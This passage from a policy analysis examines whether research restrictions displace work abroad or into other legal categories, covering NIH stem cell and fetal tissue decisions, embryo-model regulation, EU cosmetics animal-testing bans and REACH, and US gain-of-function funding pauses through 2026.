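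In early 2026 Japan gave conditional approval to the first two iPSC treatments, one for heart failure and one for Parkinson's disease, according to *Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells in Non-Model Species*. Snead and Kheriaty (2026), who oppose hESC research on ethical grounds, pointed out in April that no country had fully approved a treatment made from hESCs. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Japanese approvals aren't full approvals either. It is also little evidence of which cells work better, because hESC treatments for Parkinson's disease and type 1 diabetes had by then reached the last stage of trials.

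### The NIH decisions of January 2026

On 22 January 2026, NIH stopped funding research that uses human fetal tissue from elective abortions, both in its own laboratories and through grants (NIH, 2026). It said that organoids, tissue chips and computer models had become robust alternatives. It also noted that research using this tissue had declined steadily since 2019, with NIH funding only 77 projects in fiscal year 2024.

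That decline is weak evidence that scientists no longer needed the tissue, because the decline began with an earlier restriction. In June 2019 the first Trump administration ended fetal tissue research in NIH's own laboratories and required an ethics board to review many new grant proposals. In 2020 the board advised against funding 13 of the 14 proposals it reviewed. The Biden administration removed these limits in 2021, but some scientists may have already left the field or expected the limits to return.

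The substitutes also share a problem with early iPSCs, because scientists need real fetal tissue to find out how closely an organoid resembles it. Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026) summarises a *Nature* editorial which cautioned that organoids do not yet accurately reproduce the biology of fetal cells. Private funders can still pay for work with fetal tissue, but whether they have replaced any of the lost grants is unknown.

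On 23 January 2026, NIH paused its reviews of new hESC lines and asked the public how far other methods could replace these cells (NIH, 2026). Scientists could still use the 503 lines it had already approved, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to disease. The agency had been receiving fewer requests and had last approved a line in December 2023. Its support for hESC research had been roughly flat since 2019, while its support for iPSC research was rising.

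The pause therefore stopped very little work. Scientific organisations were more worried that it would lead to limits on the lines already in use. ISSCR replied that researchers still need hESCs as a benchmark for iPSCs and urged NIH to lift the pause. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Share your feedback with the NIH* argued that scientists need new lines to study infertility and mutations that kill embryos early. FASEB also wanted the pause lifted but conceded that existing lines were good enough for checking new iPSCs. Louttit asked NIH to stop funding all hESC research.

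ISSCR also argued that new restrictions would not save any embryos, because federal money already cannot pay for deriving lines. This is slightly overstated, because closing the registry, like the 2001 cutoff, would make new lines less useful and could discourage private laboratories from deriving them. But with so few requests, the number of embryos involved must be small.

The consultation closed on 24 April. The pause was still in force in June, according to NIH's stem cell website, and the agency does not appear to have announced a decision by September.

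### Embryo models and the 14-day limit

Under the right conditions, pluripotent cells can also organise themselves into structures that resemble an early embryo, which complicates the cells' role as an ethical substitute. Scientists can make these structures, called stem-cell-based embryo models, from hESCs or iPSCs, without an egg or sperm.

Many countries forbid scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The American Ethics Advisory Board suggested this limit in 1979, and a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984. At about 14 days the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so some people think it is not yet an individual. The limit was easy to check, and for decades it was easy to obey because no one could keep an embryo alive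 that long. In 2016 two groups, in Britain and the United States, grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit.

Embryo models mostly fell outside the 14-day limit on embryo research because in most countries they did not legally count as embryos. A limit counted in days also suits them poorly, because a model's days of growth can differ from the age of the embryo it resembles. In March 2021 two groups described blastoids, which resemble an embryo about five days after fertilisation. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported a model that resembled a 14-day embryo after only about eight days of growth. It had the beginnings of a placenta and a yolk sac, and it produced enough hormone to turn a pregnancy test positive.

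The 14-day limit probably did not cause scientists to invent embryo models, even though this looks like a clear case of reclassification. Scientists built similar models of mouse embryos first, in 2017 and 2018, although the limit does not apply to mice and mouse embryos are easy to obtain. Donated human embryos are scarce, whereas a laboratory can make models in large numbers, alter their genes and compare hundreds that are nearly identical. The limit matters more for what scientists do next, because models may be the only legal way to study human development in the third and fourth weeks.

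Embryo models may not be morally equivalent to embryos. If an embryo matters because it could become a person, a model's moral status depends largely on whether it could too. In 2023 scientists in Shanghai transferred blastoids made from monkey cells into eight female monkeys. Three showed early signs of pregnancy, but no fetus developed and the signs soon disappeared. This suggests that the models resemble embryos, but incompletely. Nobody can repeat the experiment with human models, because every serious set of guidelines forbids transferring them to a womb.

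The number of embryo models could matter as much as how closely they resemble embryos. Suppose a laboratory makes 2,000 models for a project that would have used 20 donated embryos, or 100 models for each embryo. The switch then reduces expected harm only if the chance that a model has an embryo's moral status is below 1 percent. This will not trouble someone who thinks early embryos have little moral status, but it is a problem for anyone who welcomed iPSCs because they spared embryos. José Polo's group in Australia, one of the two that reported blastoids in 2021, made them from reprogrammed skin cells.

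### How regulators responded

Australian law was already broad enough to cover the new structures. It defines a human embryo to include anything with a human genome that begins organised development by any process and has the potential to reach the stage at which the primitive streak appears. The national licensing committee decided that Polo's blastoids met this definition, so scientists in Australia need a licence to make them and must observe the 14-day limit.

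A definition based on what a structure could become is harder to evade than one based on how scientists made it, but it is also harder to apply. The committee had to judge what a new kind of structure could become, which no one can ethically test. If the committee judged wrongly, Australian scientists have to follow embryo regulations for work on something much less like an embryo, which gives them a reason to do that work elsewhere.

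British law defines an embryo circularly, as a live human embryo, including an egg undergoing fertilisation or any other process that could produce one. Most people took this to exclude models made from stem cells, so scientists needed a licence to study a donated embryo but not to build a model of one. In July 2024 Cambridge Reproduction, a research network at the University of Cambridge, and Progress Educational Trust, a charity, published a voluntary code of practice. Scientists who follow it submit their projects to an oversight committee and justify how long they will grow each type of model. The code sets no single time limit, but it prohibits transferring a model to the womb of a woman or an animal.

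Late in 2024 the British fertility regulator also decided to recommend raising the limit for real embryos from 14 to 28 days, a change that would require Parliament to amend the law. A longer limit would weaken one reason for using models. That would be a setback for people who object to embryo research, unless they think the models are just as bad.

In the United States, federal funding for this work depends on whether an embryo model counts as an organism under the Dickey-Wicker amendment, a legal question that could be disputed for a long time.

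ISSCR has revised its international guidelines twice in response to this research. In 2021 it removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities. It called for public discussion of the limit and said that specialist committees could consider such work where the law and public opinion allowed it. It also divided embryo models into "integrated" ones, which contain the supporting tissues an embryo needs for further development, and "non-integrated" ones, which lack some of them. Integrated models needed full review by a specialist committee, while scientists usually only had to report non-integrated ones.

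This distinction became hard to maintain as the models improved, and ISSCR abandoned it in 2025. The revised guidelines call for every three-dimensional model to have a clear scientific purpose, a defined end point and appropriate oversight. They keep the ban on transferring a model to a womb and add a ban on growing one in the laboratory to the point where it might survive as a living being.

ISSCR cannot enforce its guidelines itself, though universities, funders and journals often expect scientists to follow them. A private company that did not want to publish could ignore them in a country with no relevant law. There is no good evidence that companies have moved embryo-model research to avoid the guidelines, and most of the known work so far has come from universities and research institutes that publish their results.

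## Cosmetics testing bans in the European Union, 2004 to 2026

A ban on an experiment usually applies only within the territory that passes it, so a company can do the experiment abroad and use the results at home. The European Union tried to prevent this by banning animal tests for cosmetics on its territory and also banning the sale of cosmetics that relied on new animal tests done anywhere in the world. The sales ban gave companies little reason to move tests abroad, but an EU law on chemicals still required some animal tests of the same ingredients.

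### The testing ban and the marketing ban

The EU first passed a marketing ban on animal-tested ingredients in 1993. It was due to start in 1998, but the EU postponed it twice because toxicologists had too few animal-free tests. In 2003 legislators adopted two bans with fixed dates.

The testing ban applies to experiments inside the EU. It has covered finished cosmetics since 2004 and their ingredients since 11 March 2009.

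The marketing ban applies to products on sale in the EU, wherever the tests took place. Since 11 March 2009, companies may not sell a cosmetic there if it or its ingredients were tested on animals "in order to meet the requirements" of the EU's cosmetics rules. Until 11 March 2013, the ban exempted tests for the effects that are hardest to study without animals: repeated-dose toxicity (harm from exposure over weeks or months), reproductive toxicity and toxicokinetics (how the body absorbs, changes and excretes a substance). The exemption then ended whether or not replacements existed, as the European Commission's *The development, validation and legal acceptance of methods alternative to animal testing* (2016) explains.

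If the EU had banned only testing, a French company could have paid an American laboratory to test a face cream on rabbits and then sold the cream in Paris. Just as many rabbits would have suffered, and Europe would have lost the laboratory work. The marketing ban removes the incentive to do this, because the company cannot use the American results to sell the cream in the EU. The ban gives the EU leverage over companies that want its customers, just as grant rules gave the American government leverage over Martin Cline, who wanted federal money.

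From March 2009 to March 2013, the testing ban covered repeated-dose tests on cosmetic ingredients, but the marketing ban did not. A company could not run such a test in the EU to satisfy the cosmetics rules, but it could run the test abroad and still sell the product in Europe. If the testing ban pushed work overseas, it most likely did so in those four years, but nobody appears to have counted the tests that moved.

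Companies must keep a file on every product that lists any animal tests of the product or its ingredients, including tests for foreign regulators. Inspectors use these files to check compliance. The European Commission reported in 2016 that 23 countries had monitored the bans and found one breach, which involved an imported product. The importer had to withdraw the product and pay a fine. Inspectors in one country later found three breaches among hundreds of checks, according to the European Parliament's *Cosmetic products. Recast. "Cosmetics Regulation"* (2019), a summary of a later Commission report.

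These low numbers are only mildly reassuring. No country had run an inspection programme specifically for the bans, and some files lacked the data inspectors needed. Four countries had particular trouble with imports from places that still required animal tests, and two of them doubted statements that no tests had taken place. Cosmetics companies themselves may not know whether ingredients were tested, because the suppliers usually order the tests.

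### China's rules and the 2016 court ruling

For many years, China required animal tests of imported cosmetics. In 2014 it dropped the requirement for ordinary cosmetics made in China but kept it for imports. A European company that wanted to sell in both markets therefore had to arrange animal tests for China that it could not use in the EU.

The European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients, a trade association, took this problem to court in Britain. Some of its members had tested ingredients on animals outside the EU in order to sell products containing them in China or Japan, and wanted to know whether they could sell the same products in Europe. The British court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in September 2016 in case C-592/14.

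The court decided that the marketing ban applies if a company relies on results from animal tests in its product safety report, the document that shows the product is safe for consumers. The ban applies regardless of where the test took place or which country's law required it. But recording the test in the product file does not trigger the ban. A company may therefore test a lipstick ingredient on animals to comply with Chinese law and sell the lipstick in Europe, as long as it shows the lipstick is safe without using those results.

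The EU's bans did not displace tests that China required anyway, though campaigners might see a loophole in the ruling. A stricter ruling could have prevented some of these tests by making companies choose between the two markets. A looser one would have encouraged displacement by letting companies test for China and use the results in Europe. The actual ruling leaves a smaller incentive, because a company that knows from a Chinese test that an ingredient is harmless takes less risk when it relies on cell tests for its European safety report. How often this happens is unknown.

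Since 1 May 2021, importers of ordinary cosmetics, such as shampoo and most make-up, have been able to avoid animal tests in China if authorities in the exporting country certify the quality of manufacturing and the company supplies an adequate safety assessment. There are exceptions, including some children's products. When the change took effect, China still required animal tests for new ingredients and for "special" cosmetics, which include hair dyes and sunscreens.

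The change removed much of the conflict between the two sets of rules, though it is unclear how much the EU influenced it. The Commission has promoted its ban abroad, and India and Israel adopted import bans in about 2013 and 2014. If Europe's example persuaded any of these governments, some tests outside Europe stopped because of the EU's bans, and the displacement share for those tests is negative.

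No one has counted the cosmetics tests that companies moved out of the EU because of the bans. The EU's statistics cover only animals used in the EU, and the Commission stopped reporting cosmetics tests separately after 2013. The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) includes an aim to obtain data on animals used elsewhere to satisfy EU laws. Even those data would not show which tests would have taken place in Europe without the bans.

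### Why ingredients still undergo animal tests in Europe

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, dates from 2006. It requires companies to register any chemical they make in the EU or import into it in quantities above one tonne a year, and to supply evidence about its hazards. They must supply more evidence at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Companies may test on animals only as a last resort, but the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) can order a test if it rejects the alternatives a company has offered.

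Most cosmetic ingredients also have other uses, for example in cleaning products or medicines, and the cosmetics bans do not prevent animal tests for those uses. ECHA's *Cosmetics Regulation and REACH* gives two reasons why even ingredients used only in cosmetics may still need animal tests. The cosmetics rules protect consumers but not factory workers, who may handle an ingredient more often, in larger amounts and at higher concentrations. They also do not cover harm to the environment.

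Animal protection groups regard this as an evasion of the ban. In a joint statement published by ALTEX, a journal on alternatives to animal experiments, five of them argued that ingredients with a long record of safe use need no new tests. They said a new ingredient should not be introduced until regulators can establish its safety without animal tests.

### Counting the tests

*Continuing Animal Tests on Cosmetic Ingredients for REACH in the EU* (Knight, Rovida and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on how often this happens. Knight worked for a beauty company, Rovida for a centre that promotes alternatives to animal tests, and another author for a chemicals manufacturer.

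In December 2020, researchers searched ECHA's public database and found 3,206 registration dossiers that listed cosmetics as a use. They removed every substance with another reported use, along with unclear cases and inactive registrations, which left 419 dossiers on 413 substances. Because companies enter their test data in different ways, the researchers checked each dossier manually and recorded the type and date of each study.

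Of the 419 dossiers, 63 reported animal tests for effects on human health that were done after the relevant deadline, in March 2009 or March 2013. These dossiers contained 104 such tests. Knight and colleagues judged that companies had done 88 of them for REACH and 16 for some other purpose, such as a medical device or a foreign regulator. Companies had directly confirmed the purpose of only 22 of the 88. The evidence for the other 66 was indirect but fairly good. For example, many of the tests were done just before a registration deadline or followed the sequence of methods that REACH guidance recommends.

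They also checked whether China's rules could explain the tests on the 42 substances whose purpose was still unconfirmed. Sixteen were already on China's list of permitted ingredients when they were tested, so they would not have needed approval there. For another 18, the laboratory animals came from outside China, which makes a Chinese laboratory unlikely. The dossiers for the remaining eight did not give the animals' source. Rules in other countries were harder to exclude, and up to 27 of the 104 tests might have been for a foreign regulator.

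The 15 percent obtained by dividing 63 by 419 is not the share of work that the bans displaced. The denominator for that share would be the number of tests the bans removed, but the 419 are registered substances, many of which might never have needed another animal test under any rules. The 63 are also the wrong numerator, because they include every substance with a later test, whether or not the bans caused it.

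The bans probably did not displace most of these tests. REACH would have required evidence about workers even if the EU had never restricted cosmetics testing. If a company had sold an ingredient for decades and ECHA then ordered a new study because it found the old ones inadequate, the bans did not cause that test, although they failed to prevent it.

A newer ingredient could be different, because the bans may only move its testing to another law. Without the bans, its maker might have tested it on rats to show that it was safe for consumers and later submitted the same study under REACH. Since the bans leave the maker without that study, it may have to do one for REACH once production grows. The rats then undergo the same test, which is reclassification with a harm ratio of about 1. Ingredients that never reach the relevant tonnage avoid the test.

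Suppose the bans stopped 400 cosmetics tests, and 10 of the 88 REACH tests were necessary only because of the missing cosmetics data. The displacement share would be 10/400, or 2.5 percent. If the number were 80 instead of 10, the share would be 20 percent. The dossiers include neither the number of tests stopped nor the number of REACH tests that the bans made necessary.

The study also does not cover the more than 2,700 dossiers on substances with other uses, or ingredients below one tonne a year. Its count of 104 tests excludes 26 fish tests done since 2009 to assess environmental harm, a type of testing the cosmetics bans never covered. The count also excludes some preliminary studies that laboratories used to choose a dose, although these can involve many animals.

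Reclassification makes tests less visible even when it does not make them more harmful. EU statistics record all REACH tests under "industrial chemicals legislation", so the report published in 2020 could state that no testing was done for the cosmetics rules. A shopper or legislator could not have learned from that report about the tests that Knight and colleagues found.

### How far testing fell

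The same dossiers show a large fall in animal testing. They contain 2,180 animal tests on cosmetics-only substances, about 88 percent of which date from before 2009.

The fall after 2009 varied greatly by type of test. Tests for skin irritation, eye irritation and genetic damage, which all have non-animal replacements, fell by about 90 percent. Tests for acute toxicity (poisoning from a single dose) and repeated-dose toxicity had no validated replacement and fell by 51 percent. Tests for reproductive toxicity rose by 4 percent. A complete ban should have ended all of these tests if no other law required them, so the pattern suggests that REACH kept up demand wherever companies lacked an accepted alternative.

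Testing fell again after the March 2013 deadline. For the effects that Knight and colleagues place under that deadline, including skin allergy, the dossiers contain 81 tests from between 2009 and the deadline, and 37 from the nearly eight years after it. The rate dropped from about 19 tests a year to about five.

The marketing ban may not explain the whole drop. REACH's registration deadlines in 2010 and 2013 covered the chemicals produced in the largest quantities, which need the most elaborate tests, so the number would probably have fallen after 2013 anyway. Some companies may also have hurried to finish tests before the ban took effect, which would exaggerate the drop. A comparison with similar chemicals that have no cosmetic use would help separate these causes, but Knight and colleagues did not make one.

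### The Symrise case

The German company Symrise challenged ECHA over two sunscreen ingredients used only in cosmetics, homosalate and 2-ethylhexyl salicylate. In March 2018 ECHA had ordered studies of homosalate that included three on animals, one for harm from repeated doses, one for harm to fetuses and one for effects on fertility and offspring. The animals would receive the substance by mouth. PoliticsHome's *European Court decision renders ban on animal testing for cosmetics meaningless* put the total for both ingredients at more than 5,500 animals, including rats, rabbits and fish.

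Symrise appealed, and ECHA's Board of Appeal rejected its case in August 2020. The company then went to the EU's General Court, where campaign groups supported it.

Symrise argued that REACH applies "without prejudice" to the cosmetics rules on animal testing, so ECHA could not order a test that those rules forbid. It also argued that the tests were unnecessary because the EU's scientific advisers had already assessed the ingredient's safety for consumers. Consumers rub sunscreen into their skin repeatedly and without protective equipment, and some belong to vulnerable groups, so Symrise reasoned that the ingredient should also be safe for workers, who try to avoid touching it.

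In *Symrise v ECHA*, the EU General Court rejected both arguments on 22 November 2023. The judges applied the 2016 ruling on the marketing ban to the testing ban because the two bans use the same words. On that reading, the cosmetics rules forbid only tests that a company uses in its product safety report. A test for REACH has another purpose, so it is legal.

On safety, the court held that the cosmetics rules protect people who use the finished product, while REACH covers exposure at every stage of a chemical's life, including in the factory. A company can ask ECHA to waive the tests if it shows that exposure is negligible at all of these stages. Symrise had not applied for this waiver, and workers in the EU could come into contact with homosalate while making sunscreen.

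The decision establishes only that Symrise had to provide the evidence REACH requires. It leaves open whether homosalate endangers workers. Symrise also lost the parallel case on the other ingredient, according to CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *“Toothless” ban on animal testing for cosmetics “virtually meaningless”* (2023), and no later ruling appears to have changed either result.

The reasoning could apply to most cosmetics-only substances, because 86 percent of their dossiers list a production stage where workers might be exposed. By March 2021 ECHA had already ordered at least 20 more animal tests on these substances, with deadlines still to come. It planned to review those below 100 tonnes a year, about 85 percent of the group, by 2027.

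Companies still have little reason to pass off cosmetics research as animal testing required by REACH. They can't rely on the test results to show that a product is safe for consumers, but if the results reveal a danger, they may have to take the product off the market. An ingredient maker also risks losing customers who want to avoid animal testing. Most of the pressure to run these tests therefore comes from ECHA and the risk of losing a registration.

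Outside the EU, the British government used the ECHA decision to justify abandoning a 1998 ban on animal tests for cosmetics, according to PoliticsHome. Britain announced in May 2023 that it would stop licensing tests of ingredients used only in cosmetics.

### REACH reform and the plan of June 2026

The EU could resolve the conflict by amending either law. The Commission had considered examining how the two laws interact, but CosmeticOBS reported that it put this on hold until the Symrise judgments. By then more than 1.2 million people had signed a petition to strengthen the cosmetics ban, and in 2023 the Commission responded by promising a plan to phase out animal tests for all chemicals.

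The prospects for a change in the law then worsened. On 27 April 2026, the European Parliament's environment committee announced that the Commission would not go ahead with its planned reform of REACH (Lorusso 2026, *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*).

The Commission published its plan in June. It contains 22 actions and more than 30 recommendations for replacing particular tests, or for reducing the number of animals or their suffering. The Commission promises to try harder to accept animal tests under REACH only as a last resort, which is already the legal standard, and to hold a conference by 2029 to review progress. Campaigners were cautiously optimistic but said that much would depend on how the Commission carried out the plan, according to Personal Care Insights' *Animal rights groups cautiously optimistic on EU roadmap*. The plan does not itself change REACH,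 so ECHA can still order animal tests of cosmetic ingredients.

### Whether the bans sped up non-animal tests

Supporters of the bans hoped they would push companies to invent better tests. The cosmetics industry had an obvious interest in such research because it could no longer use animal data, and it helped pay for some. Its trade association and the Commission jointly funded SEURAT-1, a five-year research programme that cost €50 million and ended in 2015. More than 70 universities, institutes and companies took part, looking for ways to predict the effects of repeated doses without animals.

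Regulators also accepted several replacements during these years. Laboratories can now test for skin and eye irritation on cells or tissue outside a living animal. For skin allergy, they combine several methods that each detect one step in the allergic reaction. In 2016 the EU amended REACH to make such methods the normal requirement for all three effects, including for chemicals not used in cosmetics. If the cosmetics bans made these methods available sooner, the bans also spared animals in other industries.

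But much of the work on alternatives began before the bans took effect. The Commission set up its centre for validating alternative methods in 1991, two years before the first cosmetics marketing ban became law. The OECD adopted non-animal tests for skin corrosion in 2004, five years before the testing ban reached ingredients. Companies may have been preparing for a ban they expected, but they also wanted cheaper tests, and REACH gave the whole chemicals industry a reason to want them. The EU spent more than €250 million on research into alternatives between 2007 and 2013, far more than the Commission contributed to its joint programme with the cosmetics industry.

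Comparing countries or industries with and without a ban would not settle the question, because laboratories anywhere can use a test once the OECD accepts it.

Companies also do not always use an alternative method when one exists. Knight and colleagues found 36 substances that companies had tested for acute poisoning by mouth after the 2009 deadline, apparently for REACH. Only five needed a hazard label. For most of the others, a cell test combined with a computer prediction might have been enough. ECHA's guidance allowed that combination, but only 13 of all 419 dossiers used the cell test. By contrast, they found no new animal tests for skin or eye irritation after June 2016, when REACH began to require companies to use the alternatives first. Requiring a particular method seems to have worked better than a general ban with an exception.

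The bans probably sped up the final development of methods that scientists had already identified. There is much less evidence that they helped with the harder problems. In 2019, six years after the final deadline, international regulators had still not accepted replacements for tests of repeated-dose toxicity, reproductive toxicity or cancer. The Commission acknowledged then that this gap limited the industry's ability to introduce new ingredients, so part of the work had simply stopped. In its 2026 plan, the Commission still describes replacing the repeated-dose and reproductive tests as highly challenging, and says that regulators will have to change how they judge safety as well as which tests they accept.

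## Pauses in funding for dangerous pathogen research, 2012 to 2026

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger traits. The disputed experiments could make a virus deadlier or better at spreading between people. The US government has restricted this work mainly by withholding grants, so its rules apply to foreign laboratories only when they use American money. Displacement might matter a great deal even if only a small share of the restricted work moves elsewhere, because a virus that escaped from a displaced experiment could start a pandemic, whereas a displaced cosmetics test harms the animals in it.

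### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

In 2011 laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands revealed that they had been trying to make H5N1, a deadly bird flu, spread easily between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After an outcry, flu researchers in several countries agreed in January 2012 to suspend such experiments, as molecular biologists had done before Asilomar. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, they resumed a year later. Scientists who joined the pause could not avoid it by changing funders or countries, because their promise covered the experiments themselves.

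Accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 revived the argument. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) exposed staff to anthrax and sent a deadly flu strain to a laboratory that had asked for a harmless one. NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a freezer. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity acknowledged in its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), but they made people doubt that laboratories could contain a more dangerous virus.

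On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases.) The U.S. government (2014) expected to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, but that took more than three years.

### What the 2014 pause stopped

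NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted* (McNeil, 2017) reports that when the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said it had halted 21 projects and that NIH had later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. An agency head could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Stanley Perlman of the University of Iowa received an exemption as early as January 2015 for work on an animal model of MERS for testing drugs and vaccines, according to BuzzFeed News' *The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses*.

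That left 11 projects without an exemption, and the pause was stricter for some than for others. In its answers to common questions, the U.S. government (2014) said it had stopped work under existing contracts but had only asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

The pause did not bind scientists who used private or foreign money, although the government encouraged them to join it. Two federal agencies decided that their work fell outside the pause. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) record that an internal CDC board had cleared the agency's projects, which concerned vaccines and drug resistance. The Department of Agriculture considered its bird flu research exempt because it used poultry and typically did not put the viruses into mammals. Computer modelling and the routine study of natural viruses were also exempt.

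Some scientists changed their methods. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had led one of the two ferret studies, told CIDRAP (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*) that his group had been studying how bird flu adapts to mammals without using live virus. If the pause prompted that choice, it was method substitution with a harm ratio close to zero. But Kawaoka also planned to propose follow-up tests with live virus once funding resumed, so some of the risk was only postponed.

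### The 2017 framework

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a framework for reviewing grant proposals. The framework covered any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, not just the three groups of viruses in the pause. A panel would check proposals against eight criteria. For instance, the laboratory had to be able to do the work safely, the benefits had to justify the risks, and there could be no safer way to answer the question equally well.

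Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, thought scientists could satisfy the rule on safer methods too easily by asking a narrow question. For example, only the dangerous experiment can show for certain whether one particular flu strain could evolve to spread between ferrets. But he doubted that the answer would be of much use, since every natural strain is different.

The framework also applied only to research the health department might fund, so it kept the gap in oversight that displaced work would be most likely to move into. NSABB's working group had recommended in 2016 that the government consider ways to oversee all such research in the United States or by American companies, whoever paid for it.

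### Whether the pause moved work to Wuhan

Some critics say the 2014 pause sent this research to China. The online article *NIH Failed To Monitor EcoHealth Alliance*, for example, alleges that US authorities used EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to "offshore" risky research to Wuhan after the pause began.

The dates contradict this. The Intercept (2023) reports that EcoHealth received nearly $8 million from NIH between May 2014 and July 2021 and used some of it to fund coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The funding therefore started five months before the pause. The partnership was older, since EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, and the institute's Shi Zhengli co-wrote a 2005 paper on bat coronaviruses.

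Most of the federal money that reached Chinese laboratories came through American organisations. *NIH Could Take Additional Actions to Manage Risks Involving Foreign Subrecipients* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined three Chinese institutions. Between 2014 and 2021, they received seven subawards (shares of a grant that the main recipient passes on) worth more than $2 million in total. According to Fox News, the Wuhan Institute of Virology received about $600,000 from NIH and $1.1 million from the US Agency for International Development through subawards.

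Only Wuhan University, a separate institution, had a grant directly from NIH. Fox News' *COVID origins* reported that the grant was worth $200,000 and ran from March 2018 to February 2020. It therefore began about three months after the pause ended.

Moving an American-funded experiment to Wuhan would not have avoided the pause, because the pause applied to federal money wherever scientists spent it. In 2016 NIH managers asked a committee whether experiments that EcoHealth was planning counted as gain-of-function research, and the committee let them proceed. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, from a group that campaigns on this issue, treats the decision as a serious mistake. If it was, officials failed to apply the pause to work it should have stopped. Either way, the pause did not displace this research, because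 officials allowed it to continue.

Research in Wuhan that continued under an earlier grant or with Chinese government money does not count as displaced work either, unless the pause increased it. Showing that the pause moved work there would require finding research that began or grew in Wuhan after October 2014 because an American team could no longer do it in the United States.

The obvious place to look is the 11 projects that never received an exemption. They included work on bird flu, whereas EcoHealth's grant was for bat coronaviruses, so at least part of the blocked research was a poor match for what happened in Wuhan. But nobody seems to have traced all 11. It is also possible that Chinese scientists took up some questions because American rivals had stopped. On the available evidence, the pause moved little or nothing to Wuhan, though this is partly because so few projects were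 available to move. (The origin of COVID-19 is a separate and still disputed question.)

### Oversight of the work in Wuhan

The claim that the research received too little scrutiny has much better support. The health department's Office of Inspector General concluded in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) that both NIH and EcoHealth had missed opportunities to oversee it. NIH had allowed EcoHealth's experiments on the condition that it report any modified virus that grew much better than expected. NIH learned that this had happened only from a late progress report, which it had not followed up on until nearly two years after the due date. Bloomberg Law's *NIH Negligent in Canceled Wuhan Coronavirus Grant, Watchdog Says* (2023) also describes this lapse.

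EcoHealth also had trouble supervising its partner. It told the auditors that the Wuhan laboratory had not responded to its requests for data, according to TheBlaze. NIH never sent the research for outside review under the 2017 framework because it judged the work unlikely to create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

So American officials knew less about experiments in Wuhan than they should have, and probably less than they would have known about the same experiments in the United States. That is a reason to worry about any work that moves abroad, but it does not make the Wuhan research an example of displacement, since the grant would have had the same weakness without the pause.

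### The executive order and the policy of July 2026

Concern about the Wuhan studies was one reason the Biden administration announced broader reviews of risky pathogen research in May 2024, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and ordered officials to write a stricter policy.

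NIH applied the suspension widely. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might fall under it and then removed those they thought harmless, but NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, told them to submit the full list, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Huxiu's Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were paused. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If those scientists find money elsewhere, moving the work will probably do little harm.

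The White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 28 July 2026. It replaces the 2024 rules and the 2017 framework, and bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one. If a project might fall into this category, an independent board must confirm that it does not before an agency can fund it.

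The 2014 pause defined forbidden experiments, whereas the new policy also restricts where scientists can use federal money. It does so through a category called "international research of concern", which has two parts:

- Research in a "country of concern", or by an institution or individual of concern anywhere outside the United States, cannot receive federal money. The executive order gives China as an example of such a country.
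- Research that could threaten health or security, in any other country whose oversight is inadequate by American standards, can receive federal money only after the agency has assessed the risk and the institution's ability to control it.

The ban on funding work in countries of concern covers all life sciences research, which the policy defines broadly enough to include most of biology. Officials no longer have to decide whether an experiment is dangerous, which leaves them much less room for the kind of judgement that NIH made about EcoHealth in 2016. The ban also stops much harmless work, such as a study of plants that an American university wants to fund in such a country with a federal grant.

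### Private and foreign money

Federal agencies can now refuse to fund an experiment whether it takes place in the United States or in China, but they cannot stop the Chinese government or any other foreign funder from paying for it. American scientists can still take jobs abroad, and according to a footnote in the policy, ending all such research by American organisations would require a new law.

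The policy does put some pressure on privately funded work. A university that receives federal money for life sciences must look for dangerous gain-of-function research on its premises that other funders support, and report it to the government every year. The university does not have to stop this work, but the policy strongly encourages it to. An institution or scientist that breaks the rules can lose current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

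A company with no federal grants has no such duties. The government encourages it to set up similar oversight and warns that not doing so could hurt later applications for federal funding or contracts. As in Martin Cline's case in 1980, the threat works only on people who want the government's money. A working group is considering how to regulate private research, but Congress has not passed a law to do so.

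The policy also has a gap for purely computational research. Scientists can still use federal money for software that designs new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The policy applies again if they propose to make such an agent in a laboratory. If computer studies replace experiments, the risk of an accident falls, but a published design could help someone less scrupulous.

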